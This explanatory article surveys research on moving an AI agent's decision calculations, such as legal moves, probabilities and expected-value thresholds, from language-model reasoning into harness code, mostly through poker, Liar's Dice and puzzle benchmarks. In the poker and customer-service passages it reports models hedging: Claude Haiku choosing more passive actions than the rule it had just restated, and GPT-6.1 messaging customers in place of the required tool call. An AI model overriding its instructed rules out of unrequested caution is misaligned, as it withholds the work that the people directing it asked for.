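# Moving an AI agent's decision calculations from language-model reasoning into code

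## What does it mean to move a decision from a model's reasoning into code?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop to do tasks such as answering support requests, repairing software or playing games. On each turn, the model receives a new description of its situation and writes a reply, which a surrounding program turns into an action. Much of what an agent does depends on small calculations, such as which moves the rules allow or how likely a claim is to be true. The model can work these out in its own text on every turn, or ordinary code can do it instead. In 2026 several research groups built systems that move such calculations from the text into code without changing the model.

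A single turn of the bluffing game Liar's Dice shows the difference. *DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang et al., 2026) uses a small version in which two players each have three hidden dice. They take turns bidding on how many of the six dice show a given number, so "three fives" means at least three fives. Each player must either bid higher than the last bid or challenge it. If a challenged bid is false, the bidder loses a die; otherwise the challenger does. Suppose an agent holds two fives and a two, its opponent has just bid four fives, and the agent must decide whether to challenge.

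In free-form reasoning, a model writes text while working out what to do, with no fixed procedure enforced on it. When deciding how to respond to a bid of fives in a dice game, an agent might write that it holds two fives itself, that the opponent has been raising fast and that fast raisers often bluff, and then choose to challenge or bid higher. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on language models that play games, includes notes of this kind. One note treats an opponent who keeps raising as a possible bluffer and one who challenges early as possibly honest. Another recommends testing whether the opponent holds at least two twos or wild dice "by considering the probability of their hand", but gives no number. The same model with the same dice may write something different next time and act differently.

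Code handles the turn in a few lines. The bid is true only if at least two of the opponent's three dice show a five. Each die does so with probability 1/6, so the chance is 3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 16/216, about 7%. The code then compares that chance with a fixed threshold to choose an action. One of the programs in *DemoEvolve* challenges below 30%, and with that threshold the agent challenges here. If the bid were three fives, one five in the opponent's hand would be enough, the chance would be about 42%, and the agent would raise. This calculation treats the opponent's dice as random, although someone who bids four fives is more likely than chance to hold a few.

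A threshold such as 30% can be a guess, or it can be calculated from expected value, the average payoff of an action with each outcome weighted by its probability. Count a successful challenge as +1 and a failed one as −1. If the bid is true with probability *p*, a challenge is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, or about 0.85 in the example. If the best available raise is worth *v*, challenging is better whenever *p* is below (1 − *v*)/2. Using a fixed threshold of 30% therefore means assuming that a raise is always worth 0.4, which a program can avoid by calculating *v* on every turn. When there are more than two actions, stated costs can produce several thresholds. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) considers failed software tests at Mozilla, where an agent can dismiss the failure as intermittent, pass it to a person or withdraw the code change. Under the paper's costs, the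 action with the lowest expected cost changes when the probability of a real fault reaches 12.5%, and again at 75%.

A decision computation is a calculation that an action depends on, such as listing the legal bids, estimating *p*, or comparing a challenge with a raise. Moving one into code means that code performs it on every turn where the model used to do it in prose. Che and colleagues describe their search as taking "brittle decision computations" out of the model's reasoning. The motive is that these calculations have right answers, which the model sometimes gets wrong when it works in prose.

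### The model and the program around it

The moved code sits in the harness, the program around the model that prepares its input, checks its output, calls tools and carries out actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the harness and model together. The term "harness" has no settled definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) opens by arguing that nobody has supplied a definition that can be used to decide whether a given system is one. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word more narrowly, for only the loop that calls the model, carries out the tool calls it requests and ends the run, and classes the prompt and tool descriptions as "scaffolding". The broad sense is more useful here because Che and colleagues let their search rewrite nearly all of the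 harness in that sense, including how the program summarises the game for the model, what it remembers and when it acts by itself.

The model inside stays frozen. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, do not change while the harness around it does. Che and colleagues write the aim as

*h*\* = arg max over *h* of E[*R*(*τ*, *x*)]

Here *h* is a harness, *x* is one instance of the task (one game, say), *τ* is the rollout, the complete record of observations and actions when the frozen model runs inside *h*, and *R* is the reward at the end. The search can vary only *h*, so any improvement belongs to the combination of model and harness. The same model plays as it did before if it is returned to its old harness.

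### From advice to a policy in code

A decision can be moved into code to different degrees. The lightest arrangement is advice in the prompt, such as a sentence that tells the model to challenge any bid less than 30% likely. This doesn't move any calculation into code, since the model still has to estimate the probability in text, and it can disregard the advice. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between an instruction and code with travel planning. A model may repeat a restaurant despite an instruction not to, whereas a line of code can prevent this by raising an error whenever the restaurant is already in the plan.

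That line of code is a check. The model proposes an action, the code tests it against the rules, and the model has to try again if the action fails. In Liar's Dice, a check would reject a bid that is no higher than the previous one. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) generates checks automatically for text games and compares the process to rejection sampling, which means drawing samples until one qualifies. The paper also describes a filter, where the code first produces a set of legal moves and the model then ranks them. In both cases, the code determines only whether a move is legal, not how good it is. In the example above, a raise to five fives is legal, but the bid is true only one time in 216.

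An override goes further, because it can replace a legal choice with a better one. The model's recommendation stands unless a stated condition holds, in which case the code substitutes its own action. One harness in *DemoEvolve* forces a challenge late in a run of raises on the same face if challenging has the higher expected value by a margin. A policy in code goes furthest, choosing every action based on the situation without calling the model. Lou and colleagues' version consists of plain Python and standard numerical libraries.

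Vatsa and Eiers don't go quite that far. Their controller, the code that reads the current state, carries out a move when a precomputed policy fixes one and otherwise leaves the turn to the model. Code and model therefore handle different turns of a conversation, whereas with a filter they share the work within a single turn.

The number of model calls doesn't fall steadily along this scale. It falls only when the code acts without calling the model. A check can add calls, since every rejection means another attempt. A filter still needs the model to rank the moves, and an override that waits for the model's answer before replacing it doesn't reduce calls either.

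Che and colleagues name two regions of the scale. In a neuro-symbolic division of labour, code handles rules and numbers, while the model (the "neuro" part, a neural network) handles language and the remaining judgments. In near-symbolic control, the extreme case, code makes almost every decision and the model isn't used on most or all turns. There is no sharp line between the two. In their Liar's Dice programs, the search arrived at near-symbolic control with a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, and a more even division with the stronger GPT-5.4. This pattern comes from three programs in one family of games, so it is suggestive at most.

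### Who writes the code

A person can write the code. In a system from Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba, an expert's procedure becomes source code that fixes the order of steps and calls the model only for bounded jobs such as interpreting a log. Their example for a Java program that has run out of memory includes a threshold rule of the kind above, which takes one branch if a particular region of memory is more than 90% full and another if it isn't. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of planning trips with budgets and other constraints, their system passed 35.56% of tasks. ATLAS, a team of cooperating agents that handles the constraints in natural language, passed 18.00% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Constraint violations fell from 275 to 11. The results are a good argument for using code instead of instructions, at least where someone already knows the right procedure and has time to write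 it down.

The model can also write the code itself, producing a new short program for each question that runs once. This needs no expert, but no code carries over between questions, so the model can make a mistake in one program that it avoided in an earlier one.

An optimiser searches for or computes a better harness or policy, and is distinct from the model that performs the task. It may be a coding agent that studies records of past runs and edits the harness, or a mathematical solver. The code it produces runs in every later task, so any good or bad rule in it has repeated effects. Researchers can also test the finished harness on new instances before anyone relies on it.

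However, a model can write a program without determining the decisions that program makes. In Vatsa and Eiers's experiments, a coding agent wrote the rules for reading messages, the reply templates and the solver program. The solver, a standard algorithm, then chose the move in each state using estimated probabilities and stated costs. Vatsa and Eiers distinguish their work from related work by who makes the decisions, which is a more useful distinction than who wrote the code. The same line of a program could contain a threshold that a coding model picked because it looked reasonable or one derived from costs.

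### History: 2022 to 2024

The idea of handing a model's calculations to code is older than the current agents. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model answer word problems by writing a small Python program, which an interpreter then ran. This moved the arithmetic out of the model's reasoning and into code. With Codex as the underlying model, the method solved 72.0% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K collection, against 65.6% when the same model reasoned step by step in text. The gap widened to 61.2% against 23.1% when the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. They also compared the model's text on 25 questions with and without the large numbers. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had used the same method but got the arithmetic wrong. *Complex Problem Solving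 in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter will also run a wrong program, so mistakes in setting up the problem carry through to the answer.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, applied the same approach to robots. Their model turned conversational instructions into control code with loops, conditions and exact quantities. "Move rightwards until you see the apple" became a loop that keeps the robot moving until a detector finds an apple, and "faster" became a larger velocity. In a simulated table-top world, the programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks involving instructions and objects that were not in the prompt, compared with 64% for a planner that listed its steps in natural language. The code contained decisions about how to act as well as calculations. But the model wrote a new program for each instruction, though it could reuse functions it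 had written earlier, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell beforehand whether a given program would be correct.

*Trace is the New AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) describes lasting code that improves over repeated attempts. Trace is a tool that records how a program arrived at its output and passes the record, with feedback, to a language model that rewrites the program's editable parts. In the paper's Battleship demonstration, the player had two such parts, functions called "reason" and "act", which began almost empty. The first rewrite of "reason" targeted the first unknown square. The second targeted the unknown square with the most unknown neighbours, and by the eighth iteration both functions also favoured squares next to earlier hits. The finished player was ordinary Python that scored squares by counting. GPT-4 rewrote the functions but took no part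 in the game, so the "reason" function contained no language-model reasoning despite its name. It had contained none at the start either, so Battleship is more an example of learning a policy in code from scratch than of moving decisions out of a model.

The 2026 work starts from an agent whose model already plays by reasoning in text. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a review of the area, accordingly lists Code as Policies under policy generation and AutoHarness under harness generation, where the code sits between the model and its environment. Lou and colleagues used a search to produce the legality checks, and Che and colleagues' search also produced calculations of probabilities and expected values. Che and colleagues didn't require the search to keep a role for the model, so the optimiser could also change how much of each decision the model made. Vatsa and Eiers replaced the search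 for good decisions with a calculation.

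## Why do language models get these decisions wrong when they reason in text?

A model that reasons in prose about a bid in Liar's Dice can go wrong in at least four ways. It can get the game state or the legal moves wrong, for instance by misstating its own dice. It can estimate a probability incorrectly. It can state the right rule and then choose an action that contradicts it. It can also skip a step, such as comparing a challenge with the best available raise. These errors need different fixes, even though all four can lead to the same bad move.

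Researchers often call several of these failures the "knowing-doing gap", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that writes out a correct algorithm and then fails to execute it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model whose action doesn't match its own reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from games, because a program can work out a good move and compare it with the model's.

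### Losing track of the state or the legal moves

In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and bets on how they will combine with up to five shared ones. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each of a range of models played 5,000 two-player hands, without tools, against a specialised poker program. The best performer, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, misread about 2% of its own hands, mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The mistake usually happened at the start of a hand and affected everything that followed.

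The published examples suggest that models misread suits because of how the cards are written. The benchmark writes the nine of spades as "9s", while poker players write "Q9s" for a queen and a nine of the same suit. In all five examples of a suit error, the second card is a spade. GPT-5.3, for instance, held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, called the hand "Q9s" and praised its playability. If the notation is to blame, a harness could prevent many of these errors by stating in words that the suits differ. Older models made cruder mistakes, such as when GPT-4 read a board with three fives on it as five of a kind.

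Language models make illegal moves in chess, and also in much simpler games. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had models play tic-tac-toe against a tree-search program, which chooses moves by simulating many continuations. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the smaller models, ended 23 of 100 games with an illegal or unreadable move. Against a perfect opponent, it did so in only 8. Rada and Lisý suggest that mistakes by the tree-search program, the weaker opponent, led to unusual positions that were rare in the model's training data. The three strongest models they tested had no such failures.

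### Misestimating a probability

The key probability in poker is equity, roughly the chance that a hand will win the pot. In an example from Dai and colleagues, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten of different suits to be weak and preferred to fold, although an equity calculator gave the hand about 60%. They also had GPT-4.1-mini score samples of reasoning from 0 to 2 for factual accuracy about the game. In Leduc Hold'em, a miniature form of poker, the scores ranged from 0.18 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini itself. These scores are rough, because there were only 20 samples per model and GPT-4.1-mini was also scoring its own reasoning.

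Training on good explanations improved the style of the reasoning more than the numbers in it. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 expert-style explanations, then rewarded it for actions that a poker solver rated highly. In Leduc Hold'em, the model's score for using game-theoretic principles instead of rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its factual score rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a similar result, in which a model trained on poker forum posts learned to write about ranges, blockers and pot odds but did not reliably apply these ideas.

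Dai and colleagues then trained the same 7B model to ask an outside solver for the action and the equity. In Limit Texas Hold'em, it gained an average of 45.0 chips over 100 games against four conventional poker programs, whereas the version trained without the solver lost 77.6. Training changed the weights in both cases, so this doesn't test a frozen model. But it does suggest that the model had lacked the calculation, since the version without the solver could already imitate how an expert talks.

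Some bad estimates come from a bad assumption rather than bad arithmetic. Liar's Poker is similar to Liar's Dice but uses digits instead of dice. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network called Solly to play a version in which each player holds three digits between 1 and 3. Solly played 1,000 two-player hands against each model and won 60% of them against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 was vague about probability and did not show the binomial calculation that the game calls for, the same kind that gave 16/216 in the dice example. o3 used expected values to choose its bids, which probably explains its better result.

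Yet both models generally reasoned as if nobody was bluffing, and both played deterministically, so their bids revealed what they held. o3 could be wrong about the opponent's digits even when all its arithmetic was correct. Later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also lost to Solly when they played without help.

### Misapplying a rule the model has just stated

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) reports a poker experiment that separates errors in an agent's numbers from errors in how it uses correct numbers. Language-model agents played all four seats at a simulated Texas Hold'em table. Before acting, each agent had to write four labelled lines: EQUITY, its estimate of its equity; POT_ODDS, the price of staying in; RULE, a restatement of the rule in its instructions; and DECISION, its choice to fold, check, call or raise. A program could then compare the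 lines.

If the pot holds *P* chips and calling costs *c*, the pot odds are *c*/(*P* + *c*). Ignoring later betting, a call with equity *e* gains *eP* − (1 − *e*)*c* on average, which is zero exactly when *e* equals the pot odds. Under Wang's rule, the agent should fold if its equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

Wang also estimated equity independently, using a Monte Carlo calculator that simulated 500 random completions of each hand, and applied a threshold rule to the result to get a reference action. Wang counted the model's equity estimate as wrong only if it differed from the calculator's by more than 0.15. This is a generous allowance, since the typical sampling error with 500 simulations is about 0.02.

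Claude Haiku 4.5 made 2,032 decisions over 150 hands, and 1,928 of its responses were complete enough to score. It chose the reference action in 62.1% of them. Of the remaining 731, Wang could interpret all four lines in 653, and these errors fell into three groups of similar size:

| Source of the error | Share of the 653 errors |
|---|---|
| Bad inputs: stated equity more than 0.15 from the calculator's | 37.8% |
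| Rule misapplied: plausible inputs and correct rule, but a decision that doesn't follow | 33.4% |
| Borderline: equity close to a threshold | 28.8% |

In one of the misapplied cases, Haiku wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 (as when a player must put in 10 chips to call and the pot holds 50). It then restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is far above the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, but Haiku called. It explained that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents", which is not part of the rule.

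Calling there may be reasonable by ordinary poker standards. The rule ignores position and later betting, and Wang presents it as a fixed reference, not as ideal play, so the 62.1% is a poor measure of how well Haiku plays poker. The misapplication figure doesn't have this problem, because it compares the model's decision with the model's own numbers and statement of the rule.

Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were risk-averse, meaning that the rule required a raise and the agent did something more passive. Wang argues that a model that could not compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so the pattern points to hedging. The direction alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because every possible mistake is more passive when the rule requires a raise, so the percentage depends partly on how often it did. The size of the mistakes is stronger evidence. Poor arithmetic should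 cause most mistakes near the threshold, but Haiku's stated equity was on average 0.19 above it, and more than 0.10 above it in 72% of cases. Haiku also repeatedly used phrases such as "a weak hand" in its explanations.

Wang then tested the hedging explanation directly. Two seats received the original instructions. The other two were also told to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, and to raise when the rule required it, even with a weak-looking hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently make the comparison more often than it did under the original instructions. However, about half of the misapplications remained despite the blunt instruction, and 96.4% of those were still risk-averse.

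DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering, made a different mix of errors. Only 8.4% of its 466 interpretable errors were misapplications, while 51.5% came from bad inputs and 40.1% were borderline. Misapplications made up 3.1% of all its fully readable decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. Only 62% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses had readable labels, but Wang considers the gap too large to be explained by this. About four-fifths of its larger equity errors were underestimates, so some caution may have entered its decisions through low equity estimates rather than misapplications.

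Almost all of these errors arose before the model stated its decision. When the models wrote their decision on an explicit DECISION line, Haiku's action contradicted it only 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner's 1.4%. When Wang used a simple program to pick the decision out of Haiku's prose, the apparent rate was 26.4%, mostly because Haiku mentioned several options before settling on one. Dai and colleagues did find a real contradiction in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three but then raised. Reports of a large gap between reasoning and action may be overstated if they rely on decisions extracted from free text.

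### Leaving out a step

Nothing in free-form reasoning forces a model to carry out every step of a procedure. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all required an outside tool, and some models correctly judged that they needed the tool but didn't call it. For the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, this was 42.58 percentage points more common than calling the tool after judging it unnecessary. For the version that thinks before answering, the difference was 1.96 points. Vatsa and Eiers found that Qwen3.8-27B also skipped steps in telecom customer support, often handing customers to a person while there were still checks to make.

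Provost and colleagues observed that language models playing poker seem to reason about their current hand without considering the range of hands that each player might hold. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening raise only when it had one of the very best hands, so a clever opponent could work out what it held.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that fast models, which choose from a list of actions in a single pass, skip steps even without written reasoning. Each of the 1,200 generated test situations came with a history of events and four numbered rules, and the model had to apply the first rule whose condition held. One system, JEV, answered separate questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It also chose the right action every time when given only those facts, but only 79.1% of the time when it had to work from the history. In 125 of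 its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one.

### Good estimates and worse choices

Haiku's equity estimates were within 0.15 of the calculator's in 68.8% of decisions. Estimates with this much error may still be usable, because they only have to be accurate enough to leave the best action unchanged. Vatsa and Eiers tested how large the error can get before the best action changes, using a simulated coding task where each move takes some number of minutes and the true probabilities are known.

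The task had 46 reachable states and some hidden variables. A model read a one-page description and estimated, in one pass, the probability of each outcome of each move. The researchers then used dynamic programming, a standard algorithm, to compute two tables of the best move in every state, one from the model's estimates and one from the true probabilities. They calculated the expected cost of following each table exactly. They also asked a model to choose the moves itself.

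| Who chose the moves | Expected minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Solver, using the model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Solver, using the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Model, quick judgment | 32.96 |

The model's estimates were thus as useful as the true probabilities, and the loss came from how it chose its moves. Its moves matched the true-probability table in just 59% of states after reasoning and 54% without it. Since these mismatches raised the cost by only 8% to 10%, many of them must have added little to it or occurred in states that seldom came up.

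The demonstration is clean but narrow. Claude wrote the simulated world, and Vatsa and Eiers designed its list of states to be sufficient for the decision, which real tasks don't guarantee. The estimates and quick judgments came from Claude Opus 5.5, but the reasoned choices came from the older Claude Opus 5, so a newer model might close some of the gap by reasoning. A controller that could see the hidden variables would have needed only 18.82 minutes, so missing information added about 11 minutes, far more than the 2 or 3 added by poor choices.

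*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a compatible result from a simple grid world. An agent could move badly even when the information it needed was still available inside the model. Changes in the correctness of its stated beliefs explained only a small fraction of the changes in its actions.

### Where strong models no longer fail

The simplest failures disappear quickly as models improve, as Rada and Lisý's games show. They grouped nine models into three tiers and had each model play 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against a perfect opponent. The best possible result against such an opponent in tic-tac-toe is a draw. In Nim, players take objects from piles. The second player can always win from the starting position they used, so each model had 50 winnable games.

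| Tier | Tic-tac-toe games drawn, of 100 | Nim games won, of 50 winnable |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient (GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-OSS 120B) | 76–91 | 44–50 |
| Intermediate (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 122B) | 84–99 | 49–50 |
| Frontier (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2) | 91–100 | 50 |

Nim is probably easier for models because a short formula on the pile sizes gives the right move, whereas tic-tac-toe requires them to notice threats on a board. Memory of familiar positions doesn't fully explain the results, because most models played about as well when Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe, for example as a game of picking numbers that add up to 15.

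In Connect Four, by contrast, all three frontier models won every game against an opponent that moved at random, but none won any of its ten games against a tree-search program of moderate strength. On average, they lost after making about ten moves. With ten games each, a model's true win rate against that program could still be as high as 28%, and stronger models have appeared since. Poker scores have also improved quickly. In Provost and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, which is worse than folding every time, while GPT-5.3 lost 16.

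The newest evidence is from October 2026, when Li and colleagues tested GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, for comparison with the fast ones. Given only the relevant facts, it applied the numbered rules correctly in all 1,200 situations. When it worked from the full history, it was right 92.8% of the time, and 60 of its 86 errors involved a fact it had misread. Misapplying a stated rule therefore seems to be becoming less common in models that reason before answering, as it did with DeepSeek-Reasoner, while misreading the situation has been more persistent.

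Caution may also have persisted. In simulated customer service, GPT-6.1 wrote to the customer in 16.7% of the cases where the reference action was a tool call, compared with 2.8% to 7.0% for four other systems. Li and colleagues attribute this to a preference for caution. The benchmark counts these messages as errors, although asking again before changing someone's booking can be sensible. Scoring also affects the results of their text-based cooking game, where 96% of the "errors" GPT-6.1 made after reading the facts correctly were moves as good as the reference.

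### Which failures can code remove?

Code can remove almost all illegal moves, arithmetic slips and misapplied rules if it starts from the right facts. Li and colleagues asked each model only about the facts and had code apply the numbered rules to its answers. JEV's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 99.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 79.7% to 98.7%. In Wang's experiment, code could have applied the rule to Haiku's own numbers. If that had corrected all 218 misapplications and changed nothing else, agreement with the reference would have risen from 62.1% to about 73%, but the errors from bad inputs would have remained.

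Moving calculations into code only partly prevents omitted steps. Code carries out every step it contains, but someone or something has to put the step there. In household tasks, Li and colleagues found that telling JEV its next sub-goal improved its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. A program that collected those facts perfectly would still have needed a way to choose the sub-goal. *PokerSkill* (2026), which gives a model a betting budget based on the type of hand it holds, had a similar limit. Each budget was sensible for a single round of betting, but no part of the system planned across rounds, so the agent could spend most of its budget early and then face a large raise with too little left.

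Code doesn't correct wrong assumptions about the world. The 7% estimate in the Liar's Dice example left out how often the opponent bluffs. Suppose the opponent always bids four fives when the bid is true and does so 10% of the time when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the bid is true is then 0.074/(0.074 + 0.1 × 0.926), or 44%, which is above the 30% threshold, so the agent shouldn't challenge. If the opponent bluffs half the time, the chance is 14% and challenging is right again. The arithmetic is exact in every case, but the decision depends on the bluffing rate, which the program needs as an input.

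A wrong assumption can do more damage in code than in prose. In their simulated coding task, Vatsa and Eiers also tested a controller that treated the most likely value of the hidden variables as certain. It got stuck in a loop and took 238.8 minutes per task, more than seven times as long as when the language model made the decisions.

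## How does an optimiser find out what to move?

An optimiser mostly finds out by trial and error which calculations belong in code. It writes a new version of the harness, runs the frozen model inside it and compares the score with those of earlier versions. Nobody has to tell it beforehand that the model misreads its cards or ignores a threshold rule, but it helps if the optimiser can infer this from records of past runs.

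Let *J*(*h*) stand for the expected reward of a harness *h*, the quantity that the search tries to maximise. The expectation covers two kinds of chance. The task instance *x* varies, and so does the rollout *τ*, because the same model can act differently on the same instance. Nobody can compute *J* exactly, so the optimiser uses the average reward over *n* rollouts on development seeds:

*Ĵ*(*h*) = (1/*n*) × [*R*(*τ*₁, *x*₁) + … + *R*(*τ*ₙ, *x*ₙ)]

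Researchers training a neural network use calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight. They can't do this for a harness, because it is an ordinary program, so they have to use a coding model to generate candidate changes instead.

### One round of the search

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, built a simple version of this loop, which Che and colleagues later used in their experiments. The proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, with access to a folder containing the source code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. An execution trace records what happened inside the harness during a rollout, including prompts, model replies and tool calls.

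In each round, the proposer searches the folder with ordinary command-line tools, infers why earlier harnesses failed and writes one or more new ones. The outer program checks that each new harness will run, tests it on the development tasks and adds the results to the folder. The proposer can build on any earlier harness, not only the best one. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

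One of their searches used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line. The starting harness solved 64.4% of them. The first two candidates each fixed a plausible bug but also changed the prompt to tell the model to clean up after itself, and their scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the proposer noticed that both candidates used the new prompt and concluded that it made the agent delete things it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the bug fixes, and the score rose to 63.3%.

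Three more changes to the existing logic also failed. In the seventh round, the proposer left that logic alone and added a shell command that runs before the model's first turn. The command lists the files, programming languages and package managers on the machine, which agents otherwise spend two to four turns discovering. This was the best candidate of the run. It moved a small part of the agent's work into code, since the model no longer had to decide to check what was on the machine. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the finished harness solved 37.6% of the tasks, against 33.7% for the one it started from. But the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the harness would perform on new ones.

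Lee and colleagues tested how much the proposer gains from reading the traces, using text classification with GPT-OSS-120B as the frozen model. The proposer's median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy with access to only code and scores, 34.9% with written summaries of the runs added, and 50.0% with full access to the traces.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict Lee and colleagues' result. In 180 runs, five frontier models optimised harnesses for four kinds of task. Optimisers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to improve the harness less, and optimisers requested a full trace in only 7 runs. They could already see which development cases had failed, so they may not have needed full traces. Poor progress may also have led some optimisers to read more. Lee and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause and effect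 because they deliberately withheld the traces, but it covers only one type of task and one proposer.

### Why the search has no preference for code

A calculation moves into code only when the harness that contains the code scores higher than the one that leaves it to the model. Nothing else in *J* favours code, because the reward doesn't depend on how many times the harness calls the model, how readable the program is or where each calculation takes place. Suppose a short function gets a certain decision right 90% of the time. The optimiser will tend to keep an edit that hands the decision to the function if the model gets it right 70% of the time, and to reject the edit if the model gets it right 95% of the time. This may be why Che and colleagues' search left more to GPT-5.4 than to the small Qwen model.

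The search can also lead to more model reasoning rather than less. In one of Ursekar and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 was improving a harness that answers questions about a collection of documents. It had the harness run the model three times in parallel and merge the answers. Later versions ran the model four, five and then six times, so the optimiser was gaining accuracy through extra model calls.

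What moves into code therefore depends heavily on what the score measures. Lou and colleagues' AutoHarness shows this because it uses much the same search with two different scores.

### AutoHarness: searching for legal moves, then for good ones

Lou and colleagues' project started from a chess competition between language models, in which illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. They had the same model write two Python functions for each of 145 text games. One proposes a move from the text of the board, and the other checks whether a given move is legal. They removed the lists of available moves that some games normally provide, so that the code had to contain the rules.

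In each round, the current code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. A copy stops early if the code crashes or makes an illegal move. The search collects up to five of these failures with their error messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash uses them to rewrite the code. A version's score is the fraction of its moves that were legal.

The search keeps all versions in a tree, where each rewrite branches from the version it revised, and has to choose which version to revise next. If it always picks the best so far, it may get stuck on a program with a flaw that small edits can't repair. If it spreads its effort evenly, it wastes most of it on bad programs. Lou and colleagues balance these risks with Thompson sampling, a standard method. The search keeps a probability distribution for how promising each version is, draws one random number from each distribution, and revises the version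 with the highest number. That is usually a version with a good record, but sometimes an untested one.

Lou and colleagues take the details from earlier work on code repair by Tang and colleagues. Each version gets a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1. At the setting Lou and colleagues chose, its mean is (1 + *h*)/(3 + *N*), where *h* is the version's legal-move rate and *N* is the number of unsuccessful revisions it has already had. A new version whose moves are legal 90% of the time starts with a mean of 0.63, while one whose moves are legal half the time starts at 0.50. After four unsuccessful revisions, the first version's mean falls to 0.27, and the search will probably try the second.

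A further rule determines which function to rewrite. If the checker approves a move and the game rejects it, both functions were wrong, so the model revises both. If the checker correctly rejects an illegal move, the model revises only the function that proposed it. But if the checker wrongly rejected a legal move, even a very strong one, the rule would not trigger a revision, and the legal-move rate would not show the error.

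The search took 14.5 rounds on average. Of the 32 games the researchers examined most closely, 19 needed fewer than ten rounds, while chess took 64. On new rollouts, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

Lou and colleagues describe three uses of such code: a filter that gives the model a set of legal moves to rank, a verifier that checks the model's own move, and a policy that plays without the model. They report results for the verifier and the policy. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Flash with the verifier also won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without a harness.

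The verifier didn't stop every illegal move in actual play. Flash still made illegal moves in 7 of 16 one-player games, and only 96.59% of its moves in the Fifteen Puzzle were legal. One possible reason is that the search tested the functions on moves that the code itself proposed, whereas in play the verifier checks moves that the model suggests.

To get a full policy, Lou and colleagues changed the score. A version that made an illegal move got 0, and any other got 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the game's reward between 0 and 1. This score rewarded strategy as well as following the rules, and the search took much longer, averaging 89.4 rounds. They tried this only on one-player games, because a good policy for a two-player game usually has to reason about the opponent.

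| Agent | Average reward over 16 one-player games |
|---|---|
| Policy in code, no model calls | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with verifier | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |

The policy costs almost nothing to run, whereas the two GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. It had a higher average score than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, but only because of a large win in a peg-jumping puzzle. It did better in three games, worse in five and tied in eight. It fell furthest behind in a game of choosing between options with unknown payoffs, where it scored 0.459 and GPT-5.2 scored 1.000.

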